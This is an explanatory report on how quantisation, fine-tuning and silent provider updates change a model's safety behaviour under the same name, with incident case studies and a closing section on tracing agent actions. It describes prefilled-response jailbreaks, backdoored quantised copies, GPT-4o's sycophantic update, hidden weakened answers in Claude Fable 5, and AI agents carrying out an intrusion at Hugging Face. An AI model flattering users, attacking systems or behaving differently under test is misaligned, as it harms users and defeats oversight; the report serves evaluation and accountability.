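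The model computes a score by multiplying weights by input numbers and adding the results. With the inputs 1, 1, 2 and 1, the original four weights give 0.55 and the rounded ones give 0.60. Suppose this is the score for "Sure" as the first word of the reply to a harmful request, and "Sorry" scores 0.57 in both versions. At temperature 0, the original starts with "Sorry" and the rounded copy starts with "Sure". A real score depends on far more weights, but their rounding errors partly cancel. The small error that remains changes which word scores highest only when two candidates are nearly tied.

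The first word of a reply matters because refusals depend heavily on how the reply begins. A model that has already written "Sure, here is" is more likely to comply. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used this effect to look for weakened refusals. In one test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue.

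### Copies that stay close to the original

Kaya gave 562 harmful requests with such forced beginnings to three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The original weights of two models produced identical text every time when a sample of the requests was repeated at temperature 0. The 8-bit copies wrote different text for most requests, and the judged outcome changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of them for the three models. But the changes went in both directions, and no model's overall rate of harmful answers moved by more than 1.2 percentage points, which is within the noise.

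A host can also quantise the cache of the conversation so far and leave the weights alone. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this with 320 harmful requests and found a similar pattern of changes that partly cancel out. The paper's reported rates imply that Mistral 7B refused 114 of the requests with its cache at full precision and 107 at 4 bits. About 23 refusals had turned into compliance, and about 16 answers had changed the other way. At 2 bits the model refused only 59. A hash of the weights would not reveal any of this, because the weights had not changed.

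The largest model in these experiments is Beam, which has 501 billion weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the 16-bit model refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests, compared with 89.7% for an 8-bit copy and 88.5% for a 4-bit copy. The 8-bit copy kept 99.9% of the original's median benchmark scores, and the 4-bit copy kept 99.0%. Reflection AI made and tested these copies itself, so the results reflect careful work by the model's developer and may not hold for copies made by someone else.

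Independent researchers have found similar stability in smaller models. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) asked five language experts to rate answers to 1,067 difficult safety questions. The experts judged 7.4% of the answers from the original Llama 3.1 8B unsafe, compared with 7.8% of those from a 4-bit copy. A 2-bit copy made with another method gave unsafe answers 13.5% of the time and produced far more gibberish. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), three quantised copies of Gemma 7B stayed within about a point of the original on English safety prompts. A fourth gave invalid answers 99.8% of the time, which any ordinary check would reveal.

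Quantising a model to 8 bits can change its behaviour. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights and found a significant change at 8 bits in one of them, whose refusal rate rose by 10.2 points. They also found that answers depend on which other requests share the batch under a common 8-bit method, which rounds the numbers passing through the model as well as its weights. In six models, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as switching from 16 to 8 bits did. The 4-bit method they tested did not have this problem.

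### Copies that refuse less

The most worrying results come from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which covers six models with up to about 7 billion weights in a range of formats. Kadadekar looked for copies whose quality scores were no more than two points below the original's but whose refusal rates for harmful requests were at least ten points lower. A company might approve such a copy because its text was still good. Seven of the eleven copies made with AWQ or GPTQ met both criteria. The worst was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its score for matching reference answers rose by eight.

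Kadadekar also tested copies in the formats of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and most showed little change in how often they refused requests. From 8 bits down to a 4-bit format called Q4_K_M, the refusal rate, as judged by an AI model, never changed by more than 2.7 points. The largest change was 8.2 points in the 3-bit format and 16.4 points in the 2-bit format. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of the answers it checked and confirmed the result for every copy found to be dangerous. No human labelled any answers, and Kadadekar is the sole author.

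Abbas and colleagues found a smaller average effect. They gave their eight models 520 harmful instructions and had two people label a sample of the answers. After using these labels to correct the automatic measurements, they estimated that 4-bit quantisation raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points. A program that searched for refusal phrases had recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals. An earlier version of that program had missed two thirds of the refusals in the labelled sample, some of them because its list of phrases had straight apostrophes and one family of models used curly ones.

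A capability test would catch some of the damaged copies. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B complied with 77.6% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, compared with 56.7% for the original. The copy scored 9.2% on a coding test, compared with 41.5% for the original, and 42% of its SORRY-Bench answers were repetitive enough to count as incoherent. An AI judge may have counted some of these incoherent answers as compliance.

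The larger Qwen3-4B remained coherent at 4 bits. Its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, or 13 more requests out of 300, which is close to what chance could produce. On a second test, made up of requests to deceive people, compliance rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, an increase less likely to be due to chance. Its score for following explicit instructions fell by only one point, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by more than four.

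Safety can also decline in a model that keeps its abilities especially well. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B lost the least medical accuracy of five models, yet at 4 bits its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. At full precision, the five models' refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, so replacing one model with another could change safety far more than quantising it.

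### Why the studies disagree

Kaya and Kadadekar both tested 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 3B, with very different results:

| 4-bit method | Study | Requests | Shift towards compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | Kaya | jailbreaks | −10.3 points |
| GPTQ | Kaya | jailbreaks | −5.2 points |
| AWQ | Kaya | jailbreaks | +1.0 (within noise) |
| Q4_K_M | Kaya | jailbreaks | +2.5 (within noise) |
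| AWQ | Kadadekar | direct requests | +22.7 points |
| GPTQ | Kadadekar | direct requests | +20.9 points |

The method's name is a poor guide to the result, since AWQ and GPTQ appear in both halves of the table. Software packages may implement the same method differently, and the calibration text can vary. The best method also depends on the model. Kharinaev and colleagues found that with QUIK, the share of answers an AI judge rated safe stayed at 93% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 85% to 76% for Mistral 7B. With AWQ, Llama lost more safety than Mistral.

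Kaya tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. Kaya took the rounding errors, which are the differences between the rounded weights and the originals, and either shuffled them within their groups or replaced them with random noise of the same size, then added the result to the original weights. The behaviour of the six resulting copies shifted in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error shifted each model's behaviour in the opposite direction from real quantisation, although neither reversed copy differed significantly from the original individually. Doubling the real error made each shift larger.

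These results suggest that the pattern of errors determines whether a copy complies more or less often, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. The experiment covers only three small models, but it makes the contradictory results less surprising. It also casts doubt on a common check, which measures the probability a copy assigns to the original's answers. When Kaya applied only half the real error to Llama 3.2 3B, this measure barely changed, but compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points.

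Some quantisation methods also train the model while they lower its precision, and then the training data matters a great deal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, applied three such methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat, using only ten training examples at a time. The original complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. The results for their copies were:

| Method | Bits | Harmless examples | Harmful examples |
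|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 8 | 17.1% | 75.3% |
| AQLM | 4 | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 8 | 15.1% | 65.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 8 | 41.7% | 83.2% |
| QLoRA | 4 | 42.3% | 85.3% |

The 8-bit copies were almost as unsafe as the 4-bit ones, so most of the loss of safety probably came from the training rather than the rounding. Scores on a general conversation test changed by no more than 4%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also report that a 4-bit AWQ copy, made without such training, complied with 42.4% of harmful requests. That figure is not comparable with the 0.3%, because they tested the AWQ copy with sampling settings chosen to provoke harmful answers. With similar settings, the original complied 29.8% of the time.

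Finally, the choice of test can determine whether a researcher finds any effect. When the start of the response was forced, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B that Kaya made by plain rounding went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. On jailbreak prompts that it could answer freely, the copy showed no significant change. The copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with jailbreak prompts clearly less often than the original, but showed no change when the start of the response was forced. It also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, by 5.7 percentage points, so its lower compliance did not mean that it had become better at recognising harm.

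A test with many borderline cases will also show more changed answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small model that makes decisions rather than chatting, measured how far the model's preferred option led the alternative. Quantisation changed about 0.5% of the model's decisions at 8 bits, 5.4% at 4 bits and 15.3% at 3 bits, mostly where the lead had been small. Items with such small leads made up 4% of one kind of test and 59% of another, so the same copy could look stable or unreliable depending on the questions.

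### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training examples are harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces this finding to work from 2024. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general question-and-answer datasets, and both models became more likely to give harmful answers. Another group got a similar result with school mathematics problems. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the damage in such experiments could reach its full extent after as few as 100 examples.

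Fraser and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, with all safety-related questions removed, and saved a version after each of five passes through the data. They ran each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed. On 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, every trained version complied substantially more often than the original model.

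The measured damage varied between training runs that differed only in their seed. After four passes through Dolly, one run of Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. Some of this spread came from sampling the answers at a temperature of 0.7. A developer who tests one fine-tuned version therefore learns little about the exact compliance rate of another, even if both used the same data and settings.

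The researchers then replaced the human-written answers in the training data with answers that Llama 3.2 1B had written itself. Training on these damaged safety far less, and after one pass through the Dolly dataset the model was slightly safer than before training. The procedure was otherwise the same, including the 4-bit weights, so the content of the human-written answers seems to have caused most of the earlier harm. Training data can reduce safety even when it looks harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after training on school mathematics, though deliberately harmful examples did more damage.

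Results also depend on the measure used. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same answers for whether the model complied and whether the content was harmful. As a Llama model with 1 billion weights was trained on Alpaca, its compliance rose overall between the first and fifth pass, while the harmfulness of its answers fell. A model, especially a small one, can agree to a dangerous request and then produce something useless, in which case measuring only refusals would overstate the danger.

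These experiments resemble a deployer adapting a model for its own product without adding safety examples. Large developers usually include safety training in their updates, so the results do not show how often those updates weaken refusals. But *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that black-box tests before an update cannot rule out such weakening.

### Which changes need a full retest

A full retest is justified after any further training, even on harmless data and even if the developer expects only a small change. It is also justified for quantisation methods that train the model and for copies below 4 bits. If someone else made the copy, its origin matters too, because a person can prepare a model that passes safety tests at full precision but misbehaves once quantised.

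For an ordinary 8-bit copy made without training, a short comparison with the original is usually enough. It should include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look suspicious, because a copy's behaviour can change on one kind and not the others. A new 4-bit copy needs the complete set of refusal tests, even if another copy with the same number of bits has already passed them. Q4_K_M did well in both Kaya's and Kadadekar's tests, but those results are evidence only about the copies they tested. If a host uses exactly the same file and serving settings as an earlier full test, a short check that the software runs the file correctly should be enough.

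The short comparison can be small because both versions receive the same requests. Let *c* be the share of requests on which their outcomes differ, and *d* the overall shift the tester wants to detect. If *d* is small compared with *c*, an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *c* / *d*²

requests to each version. With *c* at 10%, as for two of Kaya's 8-bit copies, a shift of five points requires about 310 requests and a shift of three points about 870. At 4 bits, where Kaya found outcomes changing on about 18% of requests for the same two models, a five-point shift requires about 570. These numbers suit common failures but not the rarest and most dangerous ones.

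## Incidents in which the name stayed and the system changed

Experiments on open-weight models show that a small change can weaken refusals. In public incidents, such changes have reached users of commercial services, often before the provider understood their effect. In most known cases, the provider later explained at least part of what had happened.

### A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview

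Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on simulated cyberattacks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. AISI noted that the model got stuck on the simulation's ordinary IT, so the failure provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

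AISI later received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. Both posts use the name Claude Mythos Preview and neither gives a version string, so anyone who quotes "AISI's result for Mythos Preview" has to specify which post it comes from.

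The rise from three completions to six could be due to chance. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, results at least this far apart would occur about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). To distinguish reliably between true rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint, which would take a lot of computation because a single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

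The "Cooling Tower" result is more informative because it shows that the newer checkpoint can complete the attack. It is unclear whether the older one could have done so with more attempts, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, that chance is 3%. AISI treats the change as real and concludes that later iterations of one model can meaningfully alter AISI's estimates. A government that relied on the first post would have believed that Mythos Preview could not complete this attack, and it could not have learned from the model's name that the finding was out of date.

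### The Llama 4 version on the LMArena leaderboard

With Llama 4, the tested model differed from the released one from the first day. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta credited the score to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download.

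LMArena listed the entry as `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`, and it ranked second. Testers soon reported that Maverick did noticeably worse on other platforms. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a week after the launch (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

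A fall of thirty places makes the difference look larger than it may have been. LMArena's scores follow the Elo system from chess, in which a model with score *R<sub>A</sub>* should beat one with score *R<sub>B</sub>* in a share

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R<sub>B</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*)/400</sup>)

of votes. A lead of 50 points means winning only 57% of the time, and many models can fit into a gap of that size.

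LMArena changed its leaderboard rules and said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants", according to The Verge's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. In Meta's favour, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that the entry's name contained the word "Experimental".

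Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the mixed reports about Llama 4's quality to outside services that needed several days to get their implementations right. That may explain why the downloadable model behaved differently across hosts, but it cannot explain the leaderboard result, because Meta had already said it used a different version there.

This was a popularity contest, and no safety result depended on it. But a safety report can go wrong in the same way if it gives a score for a model family and mentions only in passing that the score came from an unreleased model in that family. The Llama 4 case was also discovered unusually quickly because anyone could download the released weights and compare.

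### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best documented case of a provider changing the weights behind a name. The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, a week after the update. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could be a safety problem for people who turn to ChatGPT about their mental health.

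OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024, and users saw the same name throughout. For each update, OpenAI trains the model further, partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

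The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This can favour flattery. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, similarly combined to weaken the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

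OpenAI tested the update before release, and its account goes through the tests one by one:

- Automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users who try to cause direct harm. Others covered sensitive topics such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it.
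- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems. The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching it, because a test that relies on users' ratings will favour a flattering model for much the same reason that training on those ratings produces one. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

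The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and five to remove it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

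During those five days, the name GPT-4o referred to at least three systems: the old model, the new model, and the new model with revised instructions. During the rollout and the rollback, two users could have had different versions at the same time. Someone who wanted to complain about advice from April 28 could not tell from the date which version had produced it.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It acknowledged that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates, describe their known limitations, and treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a release. OpenAI publishes system cards for big new launches, so readers in April 2025 would have found nothing comparable for this update.

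### A dated Gemini name that led to a later model

Google also changed a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the name of Google's model included a date. Most developers who requested `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` assumed that it meant the version of March 25. On May 6, 2025, Google released a new version, `05-06`, with better coding skills. Logan Kilpatrick, who had defended the stability of OpenAI's API in 2023 and now worked for Google, announced the release in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025). Near the end of the post, he wrote that the March version "now points to the most recent version (05-06), so no action is required". He presented this as a convenience for customers, who would get the improved model at the same price.

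Google disclosed the redirection on the day it happened and named both versions. By Abraham and Bucknall's definition it was not a silent update, although angry developers called it one. The API also reported the change in its `modelVersion` field. Several customers who had requested `03-25` found that the field in their responses was `05-06`. Anyone who recorded that field could have spotted the redirection at once, but few people check it while everything works. One user in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long thread on Google's developer forum, had spent hours looking for the fault in his own code.

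Participants in the thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* disagreed about what a date in a model's name means. Google had warned in its documentation that preview models could change or disappear without notice, and some participants thought this settled the matter. The developer who started the thread accepted the rule but argued that it didn't cover dated names. OpenAI and Anthropic had taught customers to expect a model with a dated name to stay fixed. A dated name that can lead to a later model misleads people who would have been more careful with a name like `latest`. Another participant would have preferred Google to shut down the old name, because an error message is easier to diagnose than an app that starts to behave differently.

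Participants also described the consequences, though nobody has verified their reports independently. One said that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes because the new version used far more tokens to reason before answering. According to the thread, the maintainers of Aider, a coding benchmark, had miscalculated the cost of running the March version and could not correct the figure because the name no longer gave access to that version.

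The redirection did not apply everywhere. *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), written on May 7, found that a free version of the March model, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, still returned its own name. Developers in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* then tested Vertex AI, Google's service for business customers, comparing the text, token counts and log probabilities of answers at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. There, `preview-03-25` gave different results from `preview-05-06` and the same results as the free March version. The match in log probabilities is strong evidence, but the developers did not publish enough detail for others to check how many prompts they had used. If they were right, Google served two different models under the same dated name, depending on which API a customer used.

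The update may also have changed how the model handled sensitive subjects. In Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, Jack Darcy, a Brisbane developer building a platform for survivors of sexual violence, reported that the settings for Gemini's safety filters had stopped working after the update. *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a forum post by the app's makers, explains that the app turns a survivor's account into a structured report for the police, a lawyer or a therapist. This evidence comes from one developer and does not establish whether the new weights or a separate filter caused the refusals. Tests of harmful compliance would miss this kind of harm, since a model that refuses more often scores better on them.

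According to the thread's title, Google formally responded after eight days.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot can behave very differently without any change to its weights. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users of the social network X under the name @grok. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

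On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt in the early morning and bypassed its code review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

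These measures did not prevent a worse incident in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. On July 12, xAI said that an update to the software around the model had reintroduced old instructions telling the bot to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. The change was live for 16 hours, and xAI said it was independent of the underlying language model. If so, the results of a safety test run on the model without these instructions would have remained accurate for that model while the bot on X was praising Hitler. Published prompts help outsiders only if they match the prompts in use at the time.

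The image incident that began in December 2025 fits this pattern less well. According to press reports, X introduced a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok, and many used it to produce sexualised images of women and, in some cases, children. In January 2026, X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The button made editing pictures with Grok much easier, and the later restrictions changed what Grok would do under the same name. The reports do not establish whether the image model changed in December, so the case is better evidence about changes to the product around a model than about unannounced changes to the model's weights.

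### Serving faults and a lower default at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three separate faults, none of them a deliberate update to the model, made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic published a detailed account of them on September 17, after weeks of complaints.

The first began on August 5, when a router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers prepared for a version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take into account). At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how traffic was distributed on August 29 increased the share, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to return to it. Two customers could therefore have had opposite experiences for days, which made the complaints look inconsistent.

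The other two faults arose on August 25 and affected how the software chose tokens. One was a configuration error that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The other was a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that prepares code for a particular chip. It could make the software discard the most probable token. The weights had produced usable scores, but the software then picked from the wrong list of tokens.

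Anthropic said that its tests had not captured the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults. It fixed the routing on September 4, a month after the first fault began, although the fix reached some cloud services later. It denied ever lowering a model's quality because of demand or server load. Anthropic described effects on quality and reported none on refusals. But a fault that picks the wrong tokens could in principle affect the first word of a refusal as easily as any other word.

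Complaints returned in early 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls a wave of them after the company "quietly" changed the tool. Anthropic confirmed the main suspicion on April 23. On March 4, it had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium to shorten long waits. After users objected, Anthropic restored the high setting on April 7 and called the reduction the wrong trade-off. It also found a fault that had made the tool discard earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write more briefly that had reduced the quality of the code.

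According to Anthropic, none of this affected its API. For a month, a programmer using Claude Code and a researcher testing through the API would therefore have used different systems, even though the weights and the model's name were the same. A test at high effort would not have measured how the tool performed at its default setting.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

The system that served Claude Fable 5 users depended on what they asked. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to detect dangerous requests. For cybersecurity and biology, the service switched to a less powerful model and told the user. For requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it did not tell the user anything. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, where readers found it within hours of the release.

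Two reports in Fortune describe the mechanism differently. Goldman quotes the card as saying that the safeguard was "not visible to the user" and used "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". On this account, Fable 5 still answered, but in a deliberately weakened form. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, writes that the service would default to a less capable model. Goldman's version is more likely to be right, because it relies on the card's wording and Anthropic introduced the switch to another model afterwards.

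Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An ordinary user would probably never have encountered them, but an engineer who worked on training software could have triggered the classifier many times a day.

Anthropic argued that its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing AI systems, and that enforcing this through safeguards would avoid helping those most willing to break the rules. Hiding the safeguards has some practical value, because a visible refusal shows rule-breakers which requests to rephrase. Researchers objected that a tool should either do what they ask or refuse openly. Someone who gets a weak answer without explanation may conclude that an idea doesn't work, when in fact the safeguards had weakened the answer.

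Hidden limits also undermine safety testing. Evaluators especially want to know how much a model can contribute to AI research, but an outsider who tested Fable 5 on this through the ordinary service might have measured the weakened answers. The model would then have seemed less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it was. In Ristea and Mavroudis's notation, the content of the request is one of the circumstances *c* that determine which configuration the name reaches, so regular monitoring with a harmless prompt would have missed the limits.

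Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, a day after the release. It apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8 and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. The restrictions remained in force, and Anthropic warned that it might block more legitimate requests while it refined its classifiers.

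### How the cases compare

| Name users saw | What differed | How it came to light | What the provider or tester disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | A newer checkpoint | AISI tested both checkpoints | AISI reported the second result under the same name |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta submitted a chat-tuned version for ranking and released another | Testers and the press, within days | Meta called the entry experimental; LMArena found this unclear |
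| GPT-4o | Further training | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring, in about three days | OpenAI admitted that it had lacked a test for sycophancy and had not announced the update |
| `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | A later model | Google's launch post and the API's version field, the same day | Google announced the redirection without advance notice |
| Grok, May and July 2025 | Instructions and surrounding software | Users, within hours | xAI blamed an unauthorised edit in May and a faulty update in July |
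| Grok, December 2025 | Image editing in the product | Users and the press | X restricted the feature in January |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Routing and token selection | User complaints, over several weeks | Anthropic published a technical account |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Default reasoning effort | User complaints, over about a month | Anthropic confirmed the change and reversed it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Weakened answers to some requests | Readers of the system card, within hours | Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible |

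How quickly people noticed a change seems to have depended mainly on how strange the behaviour looked. A chatbot praising Hitler is obviously malfunctioning, but slightly worse code could be due to the user's mistakes, bad luck or a difficult task. A small rise in compliance with harmful requests would probably be even harder to notice, because most people never send such requests and those who do have little reason to complain when the model complies.

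Testing before release failed for different reasons. OpenAI tested the updated GPT-4o but did not measure the property that went wrong. Anthropic's tests in 2025 measured overall performance, which hid a fault that affected a minority of requests. AISI's first test of Mythos Preview was sound, but a later checkpoint made its results out of date. More thorough testing would have helped OpenAI, but AISI needed a second test, which it could run only because it had received the newer checkpoint.

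These cases cannot show how often such changes happen. Somebody noticed each one, and a well-known company then had to discuss it, so the cases overrepresent visible failures and providers with many users. They also make candid companies look worse, because more is known about the faults of providers that publish detailed accounts of them. The log-probability study counted suspected changes but did not measure whether any affected safety. Combining the two kinds of evidence would require knowing what share of all changes cause harm, and nobody outside the providers has the records to calculate it.

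## Tracing an action to a version and proving the link

The providers' records also matter when someone investigates a single event, such as damage to a server or a piece of bad advice. The investigator has to trace the event back to the system that caused it, and several organisations usually hold parts of the evidence. Even if they all cooperate, she may have only the provider's statement as evidence of which version was running.

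### From a trace to a served system

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a bank's AI assistant recommends a mortgage to a customer, and the underwriters later tell her that it does not suit her income. The bank had fine-tuned an outside provider's model, written prompt templates for it, connected it to a catalogue of current rates and released it to some of its customers. To find out what went wrong, the bank needs to know which version answered her, which templates and sampling settings it used, and who had approved it. Many companies keep these facts in separate experiment trackers, configuration files and emails.

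The bank at least knows that the assistant is its own. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as sending messages, browsing websites or running commands. Someone harmed by an agent may not know who operates it or which company supplies its model. The investigation then depends on five links:

| Link | Who usually holds the record | Effect of a missing record |
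|---|---|---|
| Trace in the world, such as a message, network traffic or a changed file | The person or organisation affected | Nobody can describe the event precisely enough to search a provider's logs |
| Account that made the model calls | The provider | There is nobody to warn, suspend or question |
| Session, the series of calls that belong to one task | The provider and the agent's operator | Investigators cannot separate the act from the account's other work |
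| Individual response | The provider, and the operator if it keeps logs | It remains unclear whether the model or the operator's own software chose the harmful step |
| Served system | The host, with parts held by the developer and deployer | Nobody can match the act to a safety test |

The first link and the other four lie on opposite sides of the provider's API. The victim sees what the agent did but not the model calls that led to it, while the provider sees the calls but not their effects, the agent's tools or any software that edits text before it reaches the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem *agent attribution*, or finding the operator responsible for an agent from something the agent has done.

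### How long attribution took in 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face, which runs the largest public registry of AI models, lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20, nine days after the intrusion began, that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack and begun to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in an evaluation it was running. According to Chocron and colleagues, attribution became possible only when the two investigations connected. The traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

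This case was favourable because the victim had the expertise to investigate, and OpenAI both operated the agents and supplied their model, so it did not have to ask another company for logs. But identifying the company did not establish which agents were responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

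A second case involving OpenAI took much longer. The access to a Medicare portal happened on June 18. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it on September 10, twelve weeks after the access.

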